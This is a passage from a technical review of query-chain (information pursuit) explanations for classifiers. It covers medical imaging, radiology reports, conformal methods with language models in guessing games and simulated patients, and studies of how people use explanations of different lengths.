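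### Medical images: detecting unreliable answers

Nahiduzzaman and colleagues estimate how uncertain the answering network is about each query for each image. One estimate is the entropy of the network's output. The other, *Monte Carlo dropout*, runs the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers vary.

The first version, from June 2025, leaves out every answer whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold. The 2026 version adds an alternative without a threshold, in which the querier receives the uncertainty of all candidate queries and learns to allow for it. A penalty during training encourages the querier to start with reliable queries, and a new stopping rule is meant to shorten the chain of queries. The penalty requires training images with correct answers to the queries, which are expensive to collect.

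Monte Carlo dropout detects wrong answers fairly well. Given a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one, it assigns higher uncertainty to the wrong one 80 to 96 per cent of the time, depending on the image collection. Entropy does so 71 to 91 per cent of the time.

The researchers tested the method on two collections of skin lesions and one each of breast ultrasound scans, blood cells and knee X-rays. The queries are clinical features, such as whether a lesion has a blue-whitish veil. The version that gives uncertainties to the querier was about 5 per cent more accurate on average than the plain variational method of Chattopadhyay and colleagues, and used 20 per cent fewer queries. It was also more accurate than concept bottleneck models, which use every answer. The table gives details for three of the collections, with the average number of queries in brackets.

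| | Skin lesions | Breast ultrasound | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain method, all answers | 81.2% (38) | 86.5% (7) | 52.6% (10) |
| Uncertain answers left out | 83.5% (23.7) | 88.1% (6.6) | 51.3% (8.2) |
| Uncertainties given to the querier | 90.4% (23.5) | 89.3% (7.0) | 60.2% (7.2) |
| Correct answers only | 92.3% (32.6) | 89.4% (6.9) | 71.8% (8.1) |

The last row is an ideal case in which the program uses human annotations to remove every wrong answer. It also shows that about 14 per cent of the answers about skin lesions are wrong, compared with 19 per cent of those about knees and less than 1 per cent of those about ultrasound scans. As expected, allowing for uncertainty helps least on the ultrasound scans, where the explanations still use nearly all seven queries.

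In one ultrasound scan of a malignant lesion, the method without uncertainty estimates misclassified the lesion as benign. Its first query was useful, but the network gave wrong answers to the next two, which are informative for most patients. The uncertainty-aware version started with two reliable queries and reached the right diagnosis.

The stopping rule seems to contribute more to the improvement than the training penalty, although Nahiduzzaman and colleagues say the reverse. On the skin lesions, accuracy is 82.2 per cent with neither, 81.3 with the penalty alone, 84.7 with the stopping rule alone and 90.4 with both. The stopping rule therefore adds 2.5 points on its own and about 9 when the penalty is already in place, while the penalty lowers accuracy slightly on its own and adds about 6 points when the stopping rule is already in place. The two probably depend on each other, because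 the penalty moves reliable answers to the front of the chain and stopping early then keeps the unreliable ones out.

### Evidence that the reader doesn't see

On the skin lesions, the uncertainty-aware version uses about 24 answers and beats the plain method, which uses all 38, by nine percentage points. The same kind of network answers the queries in both cases, so the answers can't explain the gap. Part of it may arise because the plain classifier handles wrong answers poorly. The rest would have to come from the uncertainty estimates, which contain information about the image that the answers don't.

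Using this information is reasonable, because a doctor would also discount a feature that is hard to see. However, the querier uses the uncertainty of every candidate query to choose the next one, so its choice no longer depends only on the answers in the explanation. This removes the guarantee against selection leakage. For example, if the network's predictions about the blue-whitish veil tended to be uncertain in melanomas, skipping that query would itself be evidence of melanoma. The classifier could learn this, but someone reading the answers would not know it.

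Listing skipped queries as "unclear" would show some of this evidence but would also lengthen the explanation. An independent judge, like the one proposed in the previous section, could measure how much of the accuracy depends on that evidence.

### Radiology reports and the answer "unknown"

*IP-CRR* applies the variational method to the text of chest X-ray reports. The task is to decide whether each of six findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, is present. The researchers built the query set from MIMIC-CXR, a public collection, as follows:

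1. Split more than 220,000 reports into about 660,000 sentences.
2. Have GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 turn some of the sentences into short facts, and train a smaller language model on the results. Use it to extract about 590,000 facts.
3. Group similar facts and keep the one nearest the centre of each group.
4. Remove near-duplicates.

This left 520 queries, such as "increased bibasilar opacities" (more cloudiness at the base of both lungs). Flan-T5-large, a general-purpose language model, uses the report to answer each query with yes, no or unknown. The querier and the classifier treat "unknown" as a third answer, so they can learn from what a report leaves out.

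An answer of "unknown" can be very informative about the label, because any disease that a report doesn't describe as present is labelled absent. If a report doesn't mention the heart, "unknown" is therefore evidence for the label "no enlarged heart", whatever the X-ray showed. The chain of queries and answers can predict the label correctly and still be a poor guide to the patient's condition.

This led to a dispute during the review of *IP-CRR*. In one example, the program ruled out an enlarged heart with 99 per cent confidence. A reviewer objected that a "stable" heart size means only that the size hasn't changed since an earlier X-ray, so the heart could have been enlarged all along. The researchers agreed that "stable" implies a comparison over time, but said the labelling rule still allows the conclusion. The reviewer was not satisfied and said one of the answers should have been "unknown".

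The table shows F1 scores, which combine the share of the program's flagged reports that have the finding and the share of reports with the finding that are flagged. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if both shares are high.

| Finding | Flan-T5-large | Concept bottleneck model | IP-CRR | CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung opacity | 0.663 | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.987 |
| Calcified aorta | 0.139 | 0.241 | 0.350 | 0.991 |
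| Support devices | 0.321 | 0.853 | 0.889 | 0.978 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.543 | 0.738 | 0.811 | 0.982 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.754 | 0.801 | 0.860 | 0.953 |
| Pneumonia | 0.299 | 0.431 | 0.451 | 0.541 |

IP-CRR beats Flan-T5-large and the concept bottleneck model on every finding. Flan-T5-large is a weak baseline, though, because it wasn't trained for the task, while IP-CRR uses the same language model for its answers and then trains a classifier on labelled reports. The best results on all six findings come from CXR-BERT, a black-box model for radiology text. The version in the table had all its layers trained on the labels.

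The gap is largest for calcification of the aorta. The researchers point out that only 5 of the 520 queries mention the aorta, while 53 mention opacity. These scores come from IP-CRR using all the queries, so stopping early didn't cause the gap. Some information is missing from the query set or lost in the answers, and the researchers also attribute the gap partly to IP-CRR having far fewer trainable parameters.

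Shorter chains do almost as well as full ones on lung opacity. *Average precision*, which measures how well a program ranks reports with the finding above those without, reaches 0.95 after 30 queries and 0.97 after 100. For most findings, the program needs up to 150 queries to become 95 per cent confident, a lot for a report that often has only a few sentences. In one published chain, the program predicts lung opacity after nine queries. The second query is "Patchy opacity at right lung base?". A "yes" to that query practically gives the label, so some short chains for this finding may explain very little.

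Thirty queries take about a second, compared with 8 milliseconds for CXR-BERT, because the language model has to answer each one. The researchers didn't test the program on another collection of reports. They say that differences in labelling between collections would complicate such a test.

### Why a language model's confidence misleads

IP-CRR uses a language model only to answer queries. *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models* (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also uses one to predict the output and to estimate which query would help most. It gets each label's probability from the model's score for the first token (a word or part of a word) of the label's name.

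These probabilities are often *miscalibrated*, meaning they don't match how often the model is right. A model might assign 95 per cent probability to guesses that are correct only half the time. If it does so after every set of answers, the estimated entropy hardly changes and information pursuit can't separate good queries from bad ones. In the experiments, the entropy estimates stayed roughly constant as answers came in, although the real uncertainty should have fallen.

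*Conformal prediction* corrects for this by checking the model's probabilities against examples with known labels. With 100 such examples and a target of 90 per cent, it works like this:

1. For each example, record the probability that the model gave to the correct label.
2. Take the tenth lowest of these probabilities as the threshold.
3. For a new case, list every label with a probability above the threshold.

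The list is called a *prediction set*. If new cases come from the same source as the examples, the set contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time on average, however distorted the model's probabilities are. A model that often gives the correct label a tiny probability ends up with a low threshold and therefore with large sets. (The formula in the paper takes the threshold from the other end of the list, which would make the sets miss the correct label nine times out of ten. This is presumably a slip, since the measured rates are mostly close to the target.)

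### From entropy to the size of a set

The size of the prediction set limits the entropy, as Correia and colleagues proved in 2024. To see why, imagine finding out the label in two steps. Learning whether it is in the set takes at most h(α) bits, where α is the permitted failure rate. If it is, picking it out of a set of size |C| takes at most log₂|C| bits. Otherwise, picking it out of all M labels takes at most log₂ M bits. Averaging over cases, and allowing for sets of different sizes, gives

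H(Y | answers) ≤ h(α) + α·log₂ M − (1 − α)·log₂(1 − α) + (1 − α)·log₂(average set size),

apart from a small correction for the limited number of examples. Only the last term depends on the query. *Conformal information pursuit* therefore chooses the query with the smallest expected prediction set, instead of the one with the lowest expected entropy.

With 20 possible labels and α = 0.1, the first three terms add up to 1.04 bits. If the sets contain four labels on average, the entropy is at most 2.84 bits. Even if every set contains a single label, the bound is still 1.04 bits, because that label may be wrong.

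The bound applies to a particular chain only if the sets reach their target given that chain's answers. There are too many possible chains to check each one, so Chan and colleagues set one threshold for each chain length, using chains that were either random or produced by a language model. These thresholds give a sensible way to rank queries, but the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the chain the program builds.

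The stopping rule doesn't provide one either. The program stops when its estimates for all candidate queries are nearly equal, which can happen when no query would help but also when all of them would help equally.

### Twenty Questions

In the first experiment, one copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model, tried to guess which of 20 animals another copy was answering about. The queries came either from a fixed list of 85 attributes or from the guessing model itself. The answers were either yes/no or whole sentences. The table gives the success rate, with the average number of queries in brackets. Uncertainty of Thought is an earlier method that computes information gain several queries ahead and handles only yes/no answers.

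| Queries and answers | Information pursuit | Conformal version | Uncertainty of Thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, yes/no | 29% (10.7) | 29% (11.3) | – |
| Fixed list, sentences | 71% (13.8) | 83% (8.9) | – |
| Model's own, yes/no | 31% (11.4) | 37% (11.9) | 57% (13.6) |
| Model's own, sentences | 65% (10.0) | 83% (10.6) | – |

The conformal version of information pursuit does better than the ordinary version when the answers are sentences. With yes/no answers there is little or no difference between them, and looking ahead works much better than either. Chan and colleagues emphasise that their 83 per cent beats the 57 per cent for Uncertainty of Thought, but their method received answers in sentences, which can contain far more information than the yes/no answers given to Uncertainty of Thought.

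The yes/no results are also poor in absolute terms. In the 2024 experiment with perfect answers, information pursuit needed 5.73 queries on average to identify an animal from a set of 50, using the same kind of attribute list. Here it had only 20 animals to distinguish and got expert answers to the fixed queries, yet it failed in 71 per cent of games. The answers were informative enough, so the program must have used them badly. The language model may not have drawn the right conclusions, and each entropy estimate came from only four random samples.

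With two other small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3-small, the conformal version did no better on open queries than asking the model directly for its next question. These models often guessed the animal within a few steps, with questions such as "Is it a dolphin?" After a "yes", the model's prediction was almost certain in nearly every calibration game, so the threshold rose close to 1 and the size of the prediction sets no longer measured uncertainty.

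In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026), a separate program, rather than the language model, keeps explicit probabilities for the possible solutions and uses them to calculate each query's expected gain. A language model then learns from this program. The tasks are recommending films, working out what a logic circuit computes and guessing a secret word, so the method has not yet been tested on clinical data.

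### Questioning simulated patients

Chan and colleagues also tested their method on MediQ, which turns questions from US medical licensing exams into conversations. One copy of Llama-3.1-8B plays a doctor who has to choose among four answers, and another plays the patient and replies from a list of facts. The experiment used 290 cases from internal medicine, 217 from paediatrics and 108 from neurology.

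In internal medicine and paediatrics, the conformal version was more accurate than ordinary information pursuit at every chain length. In neurology the two were about equally accurate. Chan and colleagues describe the results as competitive with those of a model that reads all the facts at once, which they treat as the upper limit. They suggest that the method did less well in neurology because only 36 cases were available to set the thresholds. The prediction sets there contained the right answer less often than intended.

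The entropy bound is too loose to be very informative in this setting. For neurology, the prediction sets were meant to include the right answer 70 per cent of the time. With four options, the terms that don't depend on the query already add up to 1.84 bits, and the entropy of four equally likely options is only 2 bits. If the sets contain 1.2 options on average, the bound exceeds 2 bits and rules nothing out. Set size may still rank the queries well, but it can't show that a chain has lost little information.

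The queries also made the task easier than a real consultation. Using the same queries for every patient left too many answers unknown, so the researchers wrote a separate set for each patient by turning every fact on the list into a question. In the example they gave the language model, a patient's complaint of nausea becomes "Did the patient complain about nausea?". The wording suggests the answer, and the question is available only because the record mentions nausea. The experiment therefore tests how well a program orders questions already selected as relevant and answerable, whereas a doctor has to think of the questions.

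A simulated patient is also more cooperative than a real one, who may forget a symptom or misunderstand a question. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which language models did nearly 30 per cent worse in medical conversations with people than on their own.

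## Studies with people: whether shorter explanations help

Limiting the number of queries makes sense only if shorter explanations are easier to use, and there is no point in limiting the information loss unless people can work out the decision from mathematically sufficient answers. Researchers have tested both assumptions with people, but mostly on explanations other than query chains.

### Query chains shown to people

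*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) reports what seems to be the only study with people so far that used information-pursuit chains. Forty people recruited online identified birds from six answers, such as "yellow belly (yes)", without seeing the picture. They chose among five species, labelled Bird A to Bird E so that a name like "black and white warbler" wouldn't reveal the answer. Before starting, they studied two photographs of each species and passed three quizzes.

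The study compared five ways of choosing the six answers. One was variational information pursuit, trained to predict an existing classifier's labels instead of the true species, and another was random choice. The other three were learned selectors with access to the whole image. The "literal" selector only had to give true answers. The "pragmatic" selector also had to help a second network, the listener, recover the classifier's label. The "topic" selector was a pragmatic selector that favoured the head, colours and patterns, because most people may find bills, tails and shapes hard to judge.

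The researchers report that the pragmatic selectors improved people's overall accuracy, especially the topic version. They discuss three of the birds in detail:

| Share of people's answers that were right | American goldfinch | Wilson's warbler | Black-and-white warbler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal selector | 6% | 44% | – |
| Pragmatic selector | 52% | 60% | 71% |
| Topic selector | 79% | 36% | 94% |
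| Variational information pursuit | – | – | 80% |

Guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. The literal selector did worse than guessing on the goldfinch because its six answers were true but never mentioned yellow. Each percentage comes from only about 32 responses, so the difference between 80 and 71 per cent could easily be due to chance. The researchers also picked species that the listeners identified well from the two pragmatic selectors' answers, which probably favoured those selectors.

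The six-answer limit hurt information pursuit more than the pragmatic selector, because information pursuit had used 18.8 queries per bird on average in the earlier experiments. Six yes/no answers have at most 64 combinations, so if a classifier returns 200 species equally often, six answers can identify the right label at most 32 per cent of the time. When networks read the explanations and chose among all 200 species, they were right 26 per cent of the time with information pursuit and 53 per cent with the pragmatic selector. The pragmatic selector can exceed the 32 per cent limit because of selection leakage. Information pursuit overtook it when explanations were longer.

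Because every explanation had six answers, the study doesn't show whether people do better with shorter or longer chains.

### Length and effort

In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), 130 participants in two groups compared a shorter and a longer explanation of a meeting schedule. Each group saw a different pair, and both groups clearly preferred the shorter explanation. This preference doesn't show that they understood the shorter explanation better.

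Researchers can more easily show that shorter explanations take less effort. The most careful experiment is in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Participants read rules that supposedly came from a machine-learning system that recommended meals or medicines to aliens. The recipients were aliens so that participants could not rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. Of the 900 people recruited, 367 passed the practice questions and met the other conditions for inclusion.

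The researchers varied one or two aspects of the rules at a time and estimated the effect on the time people took to answer correctly:

| Change to the explanation | Extra seconds, medicines | Extra seconds, meals |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each line's conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more newly defined concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 1.9 | 0.9 |

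New concepts had a clear effect in both settings. Length had a statistically significant effect in only one of them after correction for the number of tests, and repetition had no significant effect in either.

None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier version of the study, also found that more complex explanations took longer and were less satisfying but changed accuracy little. The type of question affected accuracy far more. In the experiment on length, asking people about a changed fact instead of a prediction cut the odds of a correct answer by a factor of four to five.

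Length may still be harmful. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they could make up for a longer explanation by spending more time on it, which a busy doctor might not do. The rules also had at most ten lines, and a reader could skip the irrelevant ones. A query chain is more like the experiment on new concepts, in which participants needed every concept to reach the answer.

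*Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) tested longer lists. Its 125 participants saw photographs of scenes with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, such as "bed", and marked each concept as present or absent. A formula then turned their marks into scores for four possible classes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each class instead.

| | 8 concepts | 16 concepts | 32 concepts | Example pictures |
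|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median time per image (seconds) | 17.4 | 27.5 | 46.2 | 11.6 |
| Concepts present that people recognised | 71.7% | 61.0% | 56.8% | – |
| Correct prediction of the model's output | 64.8% | 63.2% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

With longer lists, people spent more time on each image but less on each concept, and they missed more of the concepts present. The predictions were still about equally accurate at all three lengths. For the concept groups, the last row shows how often the class that scored highest, based on the participants' marks, matched the model's output. The researchers used only images for which correct marks would always produce a match, so every error came from misjudged concepts.

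In a query chain, the program supplies the answers, so a reader who trusts them avoids these mistakes. But a reader who checks the answers against the picture has much the same task. If people miss more than a quarter of the concepts present in a list of eight, they may not notice when a network gives a wrong answer.

Participants also chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how many of the model's predictions each could account for. The most popular choice was 16 concepts, which 33 per cent picked. Only 6 per cent chose 64 and, judging by the remaining figures, about 12 per cent chose 4. So most people were willing to read more for a more accurate explanation, up to a point. The researchers recommend fewer than 32 concepts. The average chains for digits, clothes and birds in the earlier experiments meet this limit, but those for news topics, with nearly 200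 queries, far exceed it.

The limit applies to what people have to read, so the query set can be much larger. *ConSim* (2025), which used a language model in place of human participants, found that the best number of concepts to extract from a classifier was often very high, probably because the explanations showed only the most important ones.

Other studies have mixed results. Lage and colleagues cite one in which people needed fairly complete explanations to understand accurately how a recommendation system worked, and another in which larger models of house prices were harder to predict. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 25-person study in which removing irrelevant features helped people understand a system. It also cites a survey that found inconsistent results across user studies, whether they measured trust, understanding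 or performance.

### Whether sufficient answers let people predict

The best evidence on sufficiency comes from the 2018 user study that compared LIME's weights with anchors, which are rules that preserve a classifier's decision with high probability. The 26 participants were students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course.

The students first looked at ten of a classifier's predictions, then tried to predict its output for ten new people. They did this again after seeing one explanation and again after two. One classifier predicted whether a person had a high income, and the other whether a released prisoner would reoffend. The students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". We calculated the "right overall" columns in the table by multiplying the share answered by the share of those answers that were right.

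| | Income: answered | Right when answered | Right overall | Reoffending: answered | Right when answered | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 79.6% | 54.8% | 44% | 63.5% | 83.1% | 53% |
| One LIME explanation | 89.2% | 68.3% | 61% | 55.4% | 98.1% | 54% |
| One anchor | 43.1% | 100.0% | 43% | 24.6% | 97.8% | 24% |
| Two LIME explanations | 78.5% | 89.9% | 71% | 63.1% | 72.9% | 46% |
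| Two anchors | 62.3% | 87.4% | 54% | 45.4% | 95.8% | 43% |

With anchors, the students were nearly always right when they answered, except after the second anchor for income. They were also faster, taking 13 seconds per prediction after one income anchor, compared with 28.5 after one LIME explanation. The researchers conclude that people understand when an anchor applies but tend to apply LIME's weights too widely. In two further tests, with a program that answers questions about pictures, students were right 93 and 99 per cent of the time with anchors, compared with 58 and 76 per cent with LIME.

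Anchors do less well in the "right overall" columns. Students correctly predicted more cases in total with LIME than with anchors, because they answered more often. After seeing one anchor for reoffending, they got only about half as many cases right as with no explanation, mainly because they usually chose "I don't know". Anchors are therefore better if a wrong prediction would do serious harm, but they don't give people a fuller understanding of the classifier. This is expected, because a sufficient rule covers only the inputs that satisfy it.

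Length can't explain the difference, because the LIME explanations had at most five terms and the anchors had between one and five. The explanations differed in form, since an anchor is a rule for when a decision holds, while a LIME explanation is a set of weights that the reader has to add up. A query chain with no information loss can also be read as a rule, because every real input with the same answers gets the same output. The anchor results therefore give some reason to expect people to use short chains well, though nobody seems to have tested this.

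Some decisions can't be explained by a short rule. In one example from the anchors paper, the classifier gave a man a 57 per cent chance of a high income, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including his age, occupation and marital status. A reader learns little from this rule except that the case was close.

### Queries are not equally hard

The optimisation problem counts every query as one unit of length. The timings from Lage and colleagues suggest that this is a poor measure of effort, since people spent about five times as long on a new concept as on another line.

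A simple change would be to give each query q a weight c(q), such as the number of seconds a typical reader needs to understand it. The aim would then be to minimise the average total weight instead of E|S|, and a greedy strategy could pick the query that gives the most information per second. If a query about an unfamiliar term gives 0.9 bits and takes six seconds, it provides 0.15 bits per second. The strategy would first pick a query about a familiar term that gives 0.4 bits in one second, though this might make the chain longer.

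Finding the right difficulty score for each concept would be harder. The scores depend on the reader, since "pleural effusion" is easy for a radiologist and hard for most patients. Designers can also misjudge them. The topic selector avoided bills because the researchers thought people might find them difficult, yet people identified Wilson's warbler far more often when the explanation mentioned its bill. An explanation's total difficulty may also differ from the sum of its concepts' scores, because the people who judged 32 concepts spent less time on each and recognised fewer of them.

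Time isn't a reliable measure of careful reading. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, participants took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with the most complex kind, which combined text and images. They took no longer when the explanation was wrong, which suggests they weren't checking it very closely.

### When "no" is informative

Information gain treats "yes" and "no" answers alike. In the toy example, the three "no" answers for a dog determine the output but don't describe the dog. Chains for news items also consist almost entirely of "no" answers.

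The bird study can't show how people cope with explanations that contain many "no" answers. Only about 30 of the 312 attributes are true of a typical bird, so a selector rewarded only for true answers could fill its explanations with "no". The researchers therefore gave a true "no" 40% of the credit of a true "yes". Of the 54 answers in their published examples, 53 are "yes", including all six from information pursuit. An experiment could compare chains with the same information loss but different shares of "no" answers.

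### What the reader has to know

The mathematics assumes a reader who knows p(Y | S), the correct probability of each output given the answers. A person may have different probabilities, r(Y | S). The average divergence between the classifier's output given the full input and the person's prediction is then

information loss + E[ D( p(Y | S) ‖ r(Y | S) ) ].

The derivation is the same as for an imperfect classifier in variational information pursuit. The strategy controls only the first term. Suppose the answers establish that a bird is a goldfinch, but the reader thinks it is equally likely to be a Wilson's warbler. The information loss is zero, but the reader still lacks one bit of information about the species.

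In the bird study, the listener network identified every goldfinch among 200 species from the pragmatic selector's answers, while people choosing among five were right 52 per cent of the time. The answers mentioned a yellow belly and a short bill, which people could easily mistake for the warbler's. When the topic selector's answers also mentioned the black wings and forehead, people's accuracy rose to 79 per cent.

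Missing knowledge may not be the whole reason. The researchers found that the pragmatic selector gave very similar explanations for all pictures with the same label. The listener could therefore have learnt to recognise the goldfinch partly from which attributes appeared, but people had no chance to learn this code. A query chain doesn't rely on such a code, but its reader still needs to know which birds have which features.

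A program can show its own probabilities after each answer, as in the flycatcher example, but readers have to take the numbers on trust. Asking people whether they understood an explanation is a poor check of whether it helped. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), lay people and experts generally rated the outputs of a system for identifying skin diseases as understandable. But the differences between groups with and without concept explanations were small, and the researchers saw signs that people and the machine reached decisions differently.

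Testing what people learn from examples is more promising. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations* (2026), participants first studied cases with explanations, then classified six new cases without explanations. Some groups received explanations with irrelevant details removed or grouped together. The same design would work for query chains of different lengths, and it would measure both what people learnt about the classifier and how long they spent reading.
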